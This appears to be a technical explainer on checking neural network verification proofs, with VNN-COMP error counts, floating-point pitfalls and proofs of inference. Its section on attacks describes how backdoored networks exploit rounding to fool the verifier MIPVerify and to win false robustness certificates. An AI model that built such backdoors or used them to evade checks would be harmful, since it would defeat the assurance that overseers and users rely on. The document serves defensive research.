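| MNIST_FC | 512–1,024 | 540 | 37 / 30 | 166 / 212 | 336 / 58 s | 37 / 9 s |

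The times cover only the unsatisfiable queries that every method solved. The time limit was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC and 30 minutes for the other two benchmarks. PICID can't yet handle an "or" in a property, so the researchers divided each MNIST_FC property into nine queries. They also left out the largest of the three MNIST_FC networks.

PICID was 2.5 to 6 times as fast as Marabou on unsatisfiable queries. Its results on satisfiable queries were mixed, and on MNIST_FC it took almost twice as long as Marabou to find a counterexample. General-purpose SMT solvers can also produce Alethe proofs, but they are much slower on neural networks. In a preliminary test, cvc5 didn't solve any ACAS Xu queries in two hours.

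Using 16 cores made PICID faster still, but checking took longer. For ACAS Xu, the average solving time fell from 256 seconds to 147, while the checking time rose from 173 to 329. On all four benchmarks, solving and checking together took longer with 16 cores than with one. The paper suggests that the workers may be proving many of the same things, and that letting them share clauses could help.

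The networks are also small by the standards of the field. The largest has 1,024 neurons, while NeuralSAT, running without proofs, verified properties of networks with tens of thousands. (NeuralSAT can now write proofs as well, but they contain less detail, and the checker has to call an optimisation solver repeatedly to confirm them. The PICID researchers wanted to include them in the comparison but couldn't generate them because of technical problems.)

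### Did the proofs pass?

The paper states that over 99.9% of PICID's proofs were valid, but the counts in its results table give about 99.2% for both the single-core and 16-core runs. On a single core, the checker Carcara found 510 proofs valid, three "holey" and one invalid. With 16 cores, it found 516 valid, two holey and two invalid.

These percentages cover only proofs on which Carcara gave a verdict. On a single core, PICID declared 568 queries unsatisfiable, but the table has verdicts for only 514. Some of the other 54 have no proof because PICID settled them during simplification, before the proof began. For others, Carcara ran out of time or memory. A user would have a valid certificate for about 90% of all 568 "unsatisfiable" answers.

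PICID wrongly declared one CERSYVE query unsatisfiable, although Marabou had found a counterexample. Carcara reported the proof as holey rather than invalid because the error was in a part that PICID had left unproved. Anyone who accepted a holey proof as sufficient would have believed that a false property held. The gaps show where the mistake could be, so an engineer could solve those parts again with an exact solver instead of repeating the whole search.

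## Choosing a checker and judging its verdict

Verifiers other than PICID have also reported false properties as proved. VNN-COMP, the annual competition, awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance, so they settle disagreements with counterexamples. If one tool reports a property as proved and another supplies an input that violates it, the first tool gets the penalty.

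### Wrong answers in competition

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted the errors in two ways because rounding could make a counterexample violate a property on one computer but not on another. The first count accepts only counterexamples that violate the property, with no tolerance, when the organisers run them. The second also accepts those that fall short of a violation by up to one millionth.

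| Tool | Errors, exact violations only | Errors, near misses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The total number of errors rises from 62 to 495. Each tool loses exactly as many accepted "unsatisfiable" answers as it gains errors, so the 433 extra errors appear to be "unsatisfiable" (property proved) answers that a counterexample refuted.

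Most of the errors come from SobolBox, which samples inputs, looks for the largest and smallest outputs, and answers "unsatisfiable" if the range it found excludes a violation. It doesn't attempt a proof, and the true range may be wider. Without SobolBox, the totals are 7 and 58.

Accepting near misses can also make a true property count as false. The example network always outputs 0, so the property y < 0.0000001 is true. With a tolerance of one millionth, an output of 0 counts as a violation, and a verifier that correctly proved the property would lose 150 points. In 2026, the organisers therefore let a counterexample overturn another tool's answer only if it violated the property in their reference software with no tolerance.

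*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,135 errors by the thirteen tools in the main track. The total includes both wrong "proved" verdicts and faulty or missing counterexamples, and the report doesn't count them separately. Agate, an early prototype, made 955 of the errors, and its developer mentions a bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The other 180 came from NeuralSAT (94), nnenum (58), SuperSimple (14), ACT (10), SobolBox (2), CORA (1) and α,β-CROWN (1).

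These counts can also miss errors, because a wrong "proved" verdict goes unpenalized if no other tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark has 200 queries about small vision transformers, a kind of image classifier. Its designers had removed the queries for which a standard attack found a counterexample. ACT declared all 200 properties proved, while α,β-CROWN, which came second, proved 123. No tool found a violation, so ACT received full marks, but the results don't show whether all its verdicts were correct.

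Two benchmarks address this problem by building in the answers:

- SAT ReLU turns 100 logic formulas into networks, much as Sälzer and Lange did in their hardness proof. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Agate made 42 errors on this benchmark, SuperSimple 14 and CORA one.
- SoundnessBench has 60 queries, some with counterexamples planted where standard attacks have trouble finding them. NeuralSAT made eight errors and α,β-CROWN one, although the α,β-CROWN team had designed the benchmark. (Again, the results don't separate wrong "proved" verdicts from faulty counterexamples.)

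Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, took second place in the 2026 competition. It made no recorded errors. Certificates would let users rely on its answers without trusting code that an AI agent wrote. The competition doesn't yet require proofs of "unsatisfiable" answers, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

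### A checker with a proof of its own

Checkers for neural network proofs differ mainly in how much work the proof leaves them to do. Marabou's proofs leave very little, because the checker only has to multiply out the Farkas vectors. But Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, and nobody has proved it correct.

Desmartin and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the program they proved correct is the one that runs. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers, so rounding can't affect the result.

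Their theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree, no assignment satisfies the query at its root. The argument works upwards from the leaves:

1. At a leaf, any solution would make the combined equation equal 0. The checker has confirmed that the left-hand side is always negative, so there is no solution.
2. At a split, any solution must belong to one of the two branches. In the example network, if x is negative then h1 = 0, which satisfies the bounds of the inactive branch. Otherwise h1 = x, so the gap a1 is 0, which satisfies the bounds of the active branch.
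3. If neither branch has a solution, the node above them has none either. Repeating this step eventually reaches the root.

The first step needs only the easy half of the Farkas lemma. The second step depends on the split matching a real ReLU, so the checker compares every split with the constraints in the query.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLU neurons and a robot controller with 32. Marabou produced proofs for 506 queries. They checked the 456 proofs smaller than 5 MB, and both checkers accepted all of them. The average times per query were:

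| Network | Solving (Marabou) | Checking (Marabou's own checker) | Checking (Imandra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot controller | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Desmartin and colleagues describe Imandra as 4.56 to 4.76 times slower than Marabou, but this compares Imandra's time for checking alone with Marabou's time for solving and checking. Solving with Marabou and then checking with Imandra takes about 5.6 to 5.7 times as long as doing both with Marabou. Compared with Marabou's checker alone, Imandra is about 900 times slower on one network and 8,000 times slower on the other. Desmartin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to storing vectors as lists, and expect better data structures to help.

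The checker also handles fewer kinds of proof than Marabou can produce. It has no step for lemmas based on the shape of the ReLU function, so the researchers switched off some of these deductions in Marabou. For the example network, the checker could check the proof that splits on h1 but not the shorter one that uses a lemma.

The theorem starts from the query as Marabou wrote it, including the bounds Marabou calculated for the hidden neurons, such as h1 ≤ 1 in the example network. If a bug changed that bound to h1 ≤ 0.5, the query would exclude every x above 0.5. The checker could then correctly accept a proof that doesn't cover those inputs.

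### Proofs that record only the splits

Many of the fastest verifiers don't produce Farkas vectors, but they do split on the phases of neurons. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), by the developers of NeuralSAT, introduces a format that records only these splits, called activation pattern tree proofs (APTP). For the example network, a complete proof is:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
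(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-pwl N_1 ReLU)
(declare-pwl N_2 ReLU)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.25))
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0))))
```

The last assertion lists the two leaves, one with h1 inactive and one with h1 active. Nothing in the file explains why either leaf is impossible, so the checker has to work this out again:

1. Confirm that the leaves form a proper tree, with both phases present at every split.
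2. Read the network from its ONNX file and turn the query into constraints.
3. For each leaf, add its phases to the constraints and ask Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, whether a solution exists.
4. Return "certified" if no leaf has a solution, and "uncertified" otherwise.

A leaf may leave some neurons undecided, as both leaves here do with h2. The checker describes such a neuron with an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

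- h2 ≥ x and h2 ≥ 0
- h2 ≤ a
- h2 ≤ x + 1 − a

The constraints force h2 = x if a = 1 and h2 = 0 if a = 0. These constraints describe the ReLU exactly, but Gurobi may have to search through the possible values of these variables. In the researchers' tests, the leaves had an average of about 600 undecided neurons in NeuralSAT's proofs and about 410 in α,β-CROWN's.

The checker can therefore repeat much of the verifier's search. In the extreme case, a proof with no splits would have the original query as its only leaf, and Gurobi would have to solve the whole problem.

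The user has to trust both Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic, and about 800 lines of Python. The researchers argue on paper that the algorithm is correct if Gurobi is. They also used CrossHair to look for violations of the program's intended behaviour, but it explores the program only to a limited depth.

The APTP checker requires less trust than the Imandra checker in one respect. It builds the constraints directly from the ONNX file, so unlike the Imandra checker, it will not inherit the mistake if the verifier misreads a weight.

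In the version submitted to the NeurIPS conference, the researchers tested the method on 400 true robustness properties of 16 networks, which had between 64 and 3,920 neurons. They allowed a total of 1,000 seconds for solving each query, writing the proof and checking it. NeuralSAT with the APTP checker succeeded on 363 properties, or 91%. Marabou with its own checker succeeded on 70, only one of which involved a convolutional network.

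That comparison is between pairs of tools, and NeuralSAT was already known to handle larger networks than Marabou, so the result doesn't show that the APTP checker is faster than Marabou's. A second test is more informative about the checker, which confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs from two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. The format therefore works for more than one verifier. Every property in the tests was true, so the tests don't show how reliably the checker catches a wrong "proved" verdict.

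### Exact fractions

A program can check a Farkas vector exactly, without a theorem prover, if the verifier exports the vector's multipliers as fractions. Every ordinary floating-point number is already a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. The program then adds and multiplies these fractions without rounding, a calculation short enough to write in many languages.

The multipliers don't have to be perfect. The exact vector for the active branch of the example network is (1, −1, 1). Suppose the verifier's rounding errors turn it into (1, −0.999, 1). The combined equation is then:

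0.001·h1 − 0.001·x + 0.999·a1 − a2 − y = 0

The terms with h1 and x no longer cancel, but both variables have bounds. In this branch, h1 is at most 1, x is at least 0, a1 is at most 0, a2 is at least 0 and y is at least 0.25. The left-hand side is therefore at most 0.001 − 0.25 = −0.249, which is still negative, so the imperfect vector is a valid proof.

The same vector fails if the margin is very small. If the query had y ≥ 0.0005 instead, the upper limit would be 0.001 − 0.0005 = 0.0005. This is positive, so the checker would have to reject the vector, even though the property is still true and (1, −1, 1) still proves it.

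Exact arithmetic eliminates rounding errors in the checker, but not programming errors such as failing to examine one of the branches.

### Proving the rules once

Another approach is to prove a verifier's rules sound once instead of checking a certificate for every run. Singh and colleagues proposed this in 2025 for fast verifiers, which calculate bounds by applying a few rules repeatedly.

One common rule gives an upper bound for an undecided ReLU. If its input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, then:

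ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The right-hand side is a straight line that equals 0 at z = l and u at z = u. The proof has two cases:

- If z is negative, ReLU(z) is 0. The line is at least 0 because z ≥ l.
- Otherwise, ReLU(z) is z. Multiplying both sides by u − l and subtracting leaves −l(u − z), which is at least 0 because l is negative and z ≤ u.

For the example network, l = −1 and u = 1, so the rule gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2. Leaving out the "− l" in the numerator would give h1 ≤ x/2. At x = 0.5, that bound is 0.25, but h1 is 0.5. An attempt to prove the faulty rule would fail, revealing the mistake.

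A proof of this kind covers every neuron and every run, and adds nothing to the running time. But the proof is about the rule, and the program may not follow it. The user still has to trust the code that applies the rule, the rounding, and the part of the verifier that decides which cases are left to check, where a bug that skipped a branch would go unnoticed.

Testing can catch some of these mistakes. The verifier ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the bounds it calculated. Running the example network at x = 0.5 would expose the faulty bound above. ACT still made ten errors in the 2026 competition, so such tests can't replace a proof.

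### What the user has to trust

The table compares the options. Carcara, the checker for PICID's Alethe proofs, is included because it also works with explicit multipliers.

| Method | What the proof contains | What the user trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou's own checker | Splits, Farkas vectors and lemmas | Its C++ code, floating-point arithmetic and Marabou's version of the query |
| Imandra checker | Splits and Farkas vectors | Imandra, the code that reads the proof and Marabou's version of the query |
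| Carcara with PICID | Multipliers and resolution steps | Carcara's code, PICID's version of the query and any gaps |
| APTP checker | Splits only | Gurobi, about 800 lines of Python and the checker's own reading of the network |
| Exact-fraction checker | Splits and multipliers as fractions | Its code, its arithmetic library and the version of the query it receives |
| Proved bounding rules | Nothing for each run | The verifier's code, rounding and search, and the proof of the rules |

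For a small network in a critical system, the Imandra checker gives the strongest guarantee, if Marabou can solve the query without the unsupported lemmas. For networks with thousands of neurons, the APTP checker may be the only one of these that finishes. It is much better than no check, because a false "proved" verdict would go undetected only if the verifier and Gurobi were both wrong.

An engineer can also use different checkers at different stages. Marabou's checker adds almost no overhead, so an engineer can run it after every query during development and save the Imandra checker for the final version. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* suggests using the fastest verification settings during development, then switching at the end to settings that produce proofs that are easier to check.

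### Reading the verdict

If a checker accepts a proof, the query it received has no solution, assuming that everything in the trusted base is correct.

A rejection means that this proof failed, but the property may still be true. When Isac and colleagues tested Marabou, its checker rejected 77 leaves because their vectors were wrong, but another solver confirmed Marabou's answer that all 77 were unsatisfiable. A checker can also reject a proof because it can't read the file or doesn't support a kind of step.

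The next step is to find the leaf of the proof tree that failed. The Imandra checker can identify it, so an engineer can give only that leaf to an exact solver. If the solver finds that the leaf has no solution, its proof can replace the faulty one. If it finds a solution, the engineer should run the network on the corresponding input, because the property is shown to be false only if that input violates it.

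The APTP checker's "uncertified" verdict is stronger evidence of a problem. It means that Gurobi found a solution to a leaf's constraints, and because these describe every ReLU exactly, the solution should contain a counterexample. Rounding could still have produced a false one, so the engineer needs to run this input through the network too. An "invalid proof tree" error might only mean that the verifier left a leaf out of the proof, which is not evidence for or against the property.

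A checker can accept a proof with gaps, as Carcara did for PICID's false "unsatisfiable" answer. The property then remains unproved until another tool has closed every gap.

If the checker runs out of time or memory, it gives no verdict. More time or a different proof may help. In the APTP tests, NeuralSAT's proofs averaged 95 leaves and α,β-CROWN's averaged 230, but α,β-CROWN's leaves had fewer undecided neurons. A proof with more splits takes more space, but each leaf can be easier to check, and several processors can share the work.

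A verifier sometimes answers a query without producing a proof to check. Marabou, for example, settled some of Desmartin and colleagues' queries while simplifying them, before it started writing a proof. An engineer who needs a certificate for such a query has to switch off the simplification or use another verifier. Published success rates often leave out these cases, along with proofs that were too large to check. A fairer measure is the number of accepted proofs divided by the number of "unsatisfiable" answers.

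## Linking the checked proof to the deployed network

An accepted proof usually shows that a property holds when the network computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds the results of most calculations, so its outputs can differ from the exact ones the proof assumes. The difference is usually tiny, but whoever chooses the weights can make it large.

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In float32, a common 32-bit format for neural networks, numbers near 0.6 are about 0.00000006 apart, while numbers just above 8,388,608 (2^23) are 1 apart.

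Rounding doesn't affect the example network, whose output is always exactly 0. But suppose an engineer adds B = 8,388,608 inside the first neuron and subtracts it again at the output:

h1 = ReLU(x + B), h2 = ReLU(x), y = h1 − h2 − B

In exact arithmetic, x + B is always positive, so h1 = x + B and y = x − h2. Since h2 is at least x, y never exceeds 0. The property y ≤ 0.25 is still true, and its proof doesn't need a split.

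Now take x = 0.6 in float32. The sum x + B is 8,388,608.6, which rounds to 8,388,609. The result then depends on which subtraction comes first:

- h2 first: 8,388,609 − 0.6 = 8,388,608.4, which rounds to 8,388,608. Subtracting B gives y = 0.
- B first: 8,388,609 − 8,388,608 = 1. Subtracting h2 gives y = 0.4, which violates the property.

The same weights can therefore satisfy the property on one computer and violate it on another. With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 0 to within a few billionths. The 16-bit format float16, whose largest number is 65,504, can't store B.

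Programmers often don't control the order in which a deployed system adds numbers. *TAO* (2025) lists this order among the reasons why such systems give varying results, along with the merging of several operations into one and differences in scheduling.

### Errors in export and preprocessing

The solver usually reads an exported copy of the network, such as an ONNX file, which may compute a different function from the original. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that some exporters run the program once and record only the operations used in that run. Suppose the program for the example network also contains the rule "if x is below −0.9, return 1". If such an exporter runs the program at x = 0.5, it leaves the rule out of the file. The solver then proves y ≤ 0.25 for the file, but the program returns 1 at x = −0.95.

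Running both versions on the same inputs would probably reveal this mistake, because about one in twenty random inputs between −1 and 1 triggers the rule. But a rule that depends on a rare pattern of pixels could go undetected in millions of tests.

George and colleagues list other mismatches that leave a program running normally, such as the wrong padding around an image or the wrong attention mask (which controls the words a language model can use). Preprocessing can cause the same problem if the application scales its inputs differently from the verified network. The proof then covers the wrong region, as it does when a property uses the wrong units.

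### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on an optimisation solver with floating-point arithmetic. Their attack on an image classifier has three steps:

1. Take an image that MIPVerify reports as robust, and darken it until darkening it any further would change MIPVerify's answer.
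2. Use MIPVerify to find the image within the allowed distance that comes closest to getting a different label.
3. Randomly change its pixels by up to 0.0000002, keep the changes that bring it closer to a different label, and repeat until the running network mislabels it.

They tried this attack on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions in the software library PyTorch. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

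The attack shows that MIPVerify's guarantees don't necessarily carry over to the running network. It doesn't show that ordinary images are at risk, because it needs images at the very edge of what MIPVerify accepts. CROWN, a verifier that uses a relaxation, proved 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits robust but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose enough to leave some margin for rounding error.

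An attacker who also designs the network can remove that room. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron whose input, in exact arithmetic, can reach 0 but never exceed it. CROWN calculated that the neuron always outputs 0, but rounding errors activated it and changed the predicted label in all five implementations.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited rounding inside the verifier MIPVerify. Their network contains a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is larger than 2^53. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify's solver adds in a different order, loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0, so MIPVerify treats the neuron as always off.

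Zombori and colleagues used this neuron as a switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network changes its answer to the next digit. A small change to any test image can trigger the backdoor, so the true error rate under such changes is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

Checking a certificate would have exposed this error. The backdoor also works in exact arithmetic, so the property is false and has no valid proof. A sound checker would therefore reject any certificate the solver produced.

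As another defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size. The two copies of ω then no longer cancel. The switch either stays off permanently or becomes detectable by the verifier, each with a probability of about 50%. In a test where the backdoor still worked after the change, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The defence targets only this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

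A certificate about exact arithmetic doesn't protect against the attack that Szász and colleagues described in 2025. As George and colleagues summarise that paper's argument, a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network without being sound for the deployed one. The attacker builds a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic but misbehaves in a particular deployment, much like the altered example network when it subtracts B first. The proof about exact arithmetic is correct, so even a stricter checker would accept it. Only a proof that accounts for the deployed arithmetic can rule out the attack.

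*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) demonstrated this with a robustness certifier that uses exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. For each other label, the certifier calculates the margin, which is the predicted label's score minus that label's score. It also calculates a Lipschitz constant L, such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. If every margin exceeds L × ε, moving the input by up to ε cannot change the prediction.

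For three ordinary float32 networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances researchers normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, he searched ordinary 8-bit images for counterexamples and found none.

Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer, as in the altered example network. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust, but for 24 of them he found a nearby image that the running network labelled differently. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and an object classifier produced 204 and 370 false certificates, respectively. All three counts are minimums, because the search can miss counterexamples.

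### Leaving a margin for rounding

One remedy is to prove a stronger property, with a margin large enough to cover the largest possible rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing this margin, for example by verifying a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because an attacker can scale up the rounding errors until they exceed any fixed margin.

Murray calculates the allowance from the network. His certifier accepts an input only if, for every other label:

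computed margin > L × ε + E1 + E2

E1 bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E2 bounds it at every input within ε of the original. Suppose the computed margin is 1.00, L × ε is 0.90, E1 is 0.02 and E2 is 0.03.

1. The exact margin at the original input is at least 1.00 − 0.02 = 0.98.
2. The exact margin at any nearby input is at least 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08.
3. The computed margin at any nearby input is at least 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05, so the label stays the same.

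The second step of the argument has to switch to exact arithmetic because the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can make the network's output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs.

To find E1 and E2, the certifier works forward through the layers. At each layer, it multiplies the error so far by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, then adds the layer's own rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers. It also confirms that no number can overflow. The error limits hold for any order of addition.

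The altered example network shows how this reasoning prevents a false guarantee. If the computer subtracts B first, the only large error comes from rounding h1 and is at most 0.5. An exact proof would therefore have to show that the exact output y is at most about −0.25 to guarantee a computed output of at most 0.25. No such proof exists, because y can reach 0.

Murray's certifier rejected all the false certificates he had found, but it also rejected some true ones. The table shows the percentage of test inputs it certified under three conditions.

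| Task | Exact arithmetic | Float32 | Float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

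For the last column, the certifier also ran each input through the network in 64-bit arithmetic. This gives tighter limits on the rounding errors and on the size of the numbers inside the network.

The loss was largest for the CIFAR-10 network, at 27.2 percentage points. The 62-class character network has the same architecture but lost only 1.2 points. The rounding allowance grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the ε that Murray used.

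Checking an input takes a few milliseconds, but in float16 the allowance is so large that the certifier accepts no inputs. Murray proved his theory in the proof assistant Rocq. The certifier is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python with no formal proof, so it is part of the trusted base.

### Integer networks

A quantised network stores its weights and activations as integers, each of which stands for a multiple of some step size. Adding and multiplying integers is exact unless a result is too large to store, so the order of addition doesn't matter.

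Suppose the altered example network stores its values as whole numbers of hundredths. B becomes 838,860,800, which fits in a 32-bit integer, and x = 0.6 becomes 60. The first neuron outputs 838,860,860, and subtracting 60 and 838,860,800 gives 0 in either order. The verifier and the running network then compute the same function, provided the verifier also proves that no sum overflows.

Larger integer networks usually do need some rounding, because products grow from layer to layer and the network has to scale them down again. But the rule for this rounding is fixed, so a verifier can include it in the query. For example, dividing an integer a by 100 and rounding to the nearest integer z (with halves rounded up) is equivalent to:

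100z − 50 ≤ a ≤ 100z + 49

These constraints are linear, but z must be an integer. A Farkas certificate can't use that fact, so the proof may need the rounding rule from pseudo-Boolean proofs or further splits on z. Every scaled activation adds another integer variable, which can make the search harder.

Jia and Rinard describe a way to get exact results from floating-point hardware. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.25 and the hardware's error is always less than 0.125, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.25 removes the error.

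Binarised networks are the extreme case, so the certificates that Yang and colleagues produced for them need no allowance for rounding.

Quantising a trained network changes the function it computes, so a proof about the original doesn't carry over. The quantised network may be less accurate or may violate the property. An engineer has to verify the integer version that will be deployed.

### Fixing the execution environment

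An engineer can also specify exactly how the network must run, including the number format, the order of every sum, the software libraries and the hardware. A verifier can then model that one environment. Zombori and colleagues note that the verification result applies only to that implementation. If the order of the sums can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and a parallel sum can have exponentially many.

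Some libraries always add numbers in the same order, but *TAO* reports that they are significantly slower and require significant engineering work. Fixing the environment also makes updates harder, because a new processor or library version may invalidate the proof.

Murray's approach allows any order of addition but requires the standard rounding rules. He avoided TensorFlow in his tests because its float32 code replaces some very small numbers with 0. He worked out different constants for systems that do this, but hasn't formally verified that part. Jia and Rinard say that methods such as Winograd, which rearrange the calculation itself, would need a new analysis. They recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

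### One definition in TorchLean

TorchLean addresses the gap between the program that runs and the copy that the verifier reads. An engineer defines the network once in Lean, with an interface similar to PyTorch's. TorchLean turns the definition into a graph of operations and uses that graph to train and run the network, calculate bounds and check certificates.

TorchLean can run the graph with different kinds of numbers. For the example network, exact real numbers give y = 0, and intervals give −1 ≤ y ≤ 1. TorchLean also has its own bit-by-bit model of float32, which would reproduce the rounding of x + B in the altered network.

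George and colleagues have proved several facts about this system:

- For supported graphs, the method that calculates gradients for training gives the correct derivatives, if each operation's own derivative rule is correct.
- Each core operation in the float32 model returns the exact result rounded to float32, unless it overflows or produces an invalid number.
- The interval operations based on the float32 model return intervals that contain the exact results.

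These proofs don't cover the routines that TorchLean can use to run networks quickly on graphics processors. The routines are written in C and CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, or come from NVIDIA's own libraries. George and colleagues specify what each routine should compute, but they test or assume, rather than prove, that it does. A routine that adds numbers in an unexpected order could produce an output that the proof rules out. The proofs also don't cover Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, because Lean's kernel can't check how their operations behave.

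In a test on 30 robustness queries for handwritten digits, TorchLean's best methods proved six. An external program found bounds strong enough for 13, but George and colleagues don't count these as proved until Lean has checked the bounds. The test used Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, and a Python script first converted the ONNX and VNN-LIB files. The six results therefore depend on both the arithmetic and the script, although a network written in TorchLean from the start wouldn't need the script.

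Modelling float32 exactly is also very slow. One training step for a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's float32 model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

### Proving which weights produced an output

A user who sends a question to a company's server can't see which network answers it. The company could verify one network and run a cheaper one. Cryptographic proofs of inference address this problem in three steps:

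1. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to particular weights without revealing them.
2. For each input, it returns the output and a proof that the committed weights produce this output.
3. The user checks the proof against the commitment, without needing the weights.

Many of these proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. They take much longer to produce than the answers. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that takes about 44 minutes for each token (a word or part of a word) from LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

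The largest model in these reports is LLaMA-2-13B, with 13 billion parameters. A system called zkLLM took 986 seconds to produce the commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the network. For an answer of 2,000 tokens, *DiFR* estimates that the commitments would take about 23 days and the proofs about 18. The commitments would take far less time if the company could reuse a single commitment to the weights, but 18 days for the proofs is still impractical. Both language models date from 2023.

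*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter model. Proving took 388.3 seconds, checking took 2.36 seconds, and the proof was 183 kB. The paper proposes a faster method in which the company commits to all the values the network computed, then reveals those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds, but the proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB. Each check examines only part of the calculation, so it can miss an error elsewhere. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) keeps zero-knowledge proofs but produces them layer by layer.

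None of these proofs shows that an output is safe. If the committed network has a backdoor, the company can correctly prove that the network produced a harmful answer.

A proof of inference can complement a property certificate if both refer to the same weights and the same arithmetic. The certificate shows that the network has the property, and the proof of inference shows that this network produced the output. If the arithmetic differs, the two can conflict even when both are correct. For the altered example network, a certificate based on real numbers would show that y never exceeds 0, while a proof of inference based on float32 could show that the network returned 0.4.

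## Guarantees when complete search does not finish

Proof trees and learned clauses certify a property only if the verifier's search finishes. For many networks in use, including large language models, a complete search would take far too long, so an engineer has to accept a weaker guarantee. Some of these guarantees are still proofs about every allowed input, while others hold only on average, with high probability, or for tested inputs.

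### What stops the search

The number of phase patterns in a ReLU network can double with every extra neuron, but the difficulty of verification also depends on the number of inputs. The largest network that Kaulen and colleagues list for the 2025 competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its queries are about local robustness and range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every value in the image. Some other benchmark networks have almost 70 million parameters but at most five inputs. They can be easier to verify than their size suggests, because a verifier can split the input region into small boxes and check each one separately.

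Operations other than ReLU cause a different difficulty. Language models are transformers, which rely on attention. For each position in the input, an attention layer scores the other positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values at those positions. The usual conversion, softmax, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Fixing the phase of every ReLU doesn't make attention linear, because exponentials are curved and because the layer multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the input. A verifier can cut a curve into short pieces and enclose each piece between straight lines, but the lines still leave a gap around each piece.

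The competition's vision transformers are therefore tiny. The α,β-CROWN team built two image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three, each with at most 76,000 parameters. Each query tests whether changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range can change the label. Even on these small models, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the queries unsettled in 2026. The language model LLaMA-2-7B has about 90,000 times as many parameters as the larger classifier.

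Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. They asked whether a given transformer accepts any text at all, because most verification tasks contain this question in some form. They proved that this question is undecidable for one simplified class of transformers, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every transformer in the class.

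That proof relies on texts of unlimited length. If a text can have at most n tokens, the question is decidable. It is then NP-complete, like verifying ReLU networks, provided that running time is measured against n itself rather than its number of digits. The question is also decidable for transformers that calculate with a fixed number of bits, but it can then be as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME, the class of problems in which a "yes" may need an exponentially long certificate.

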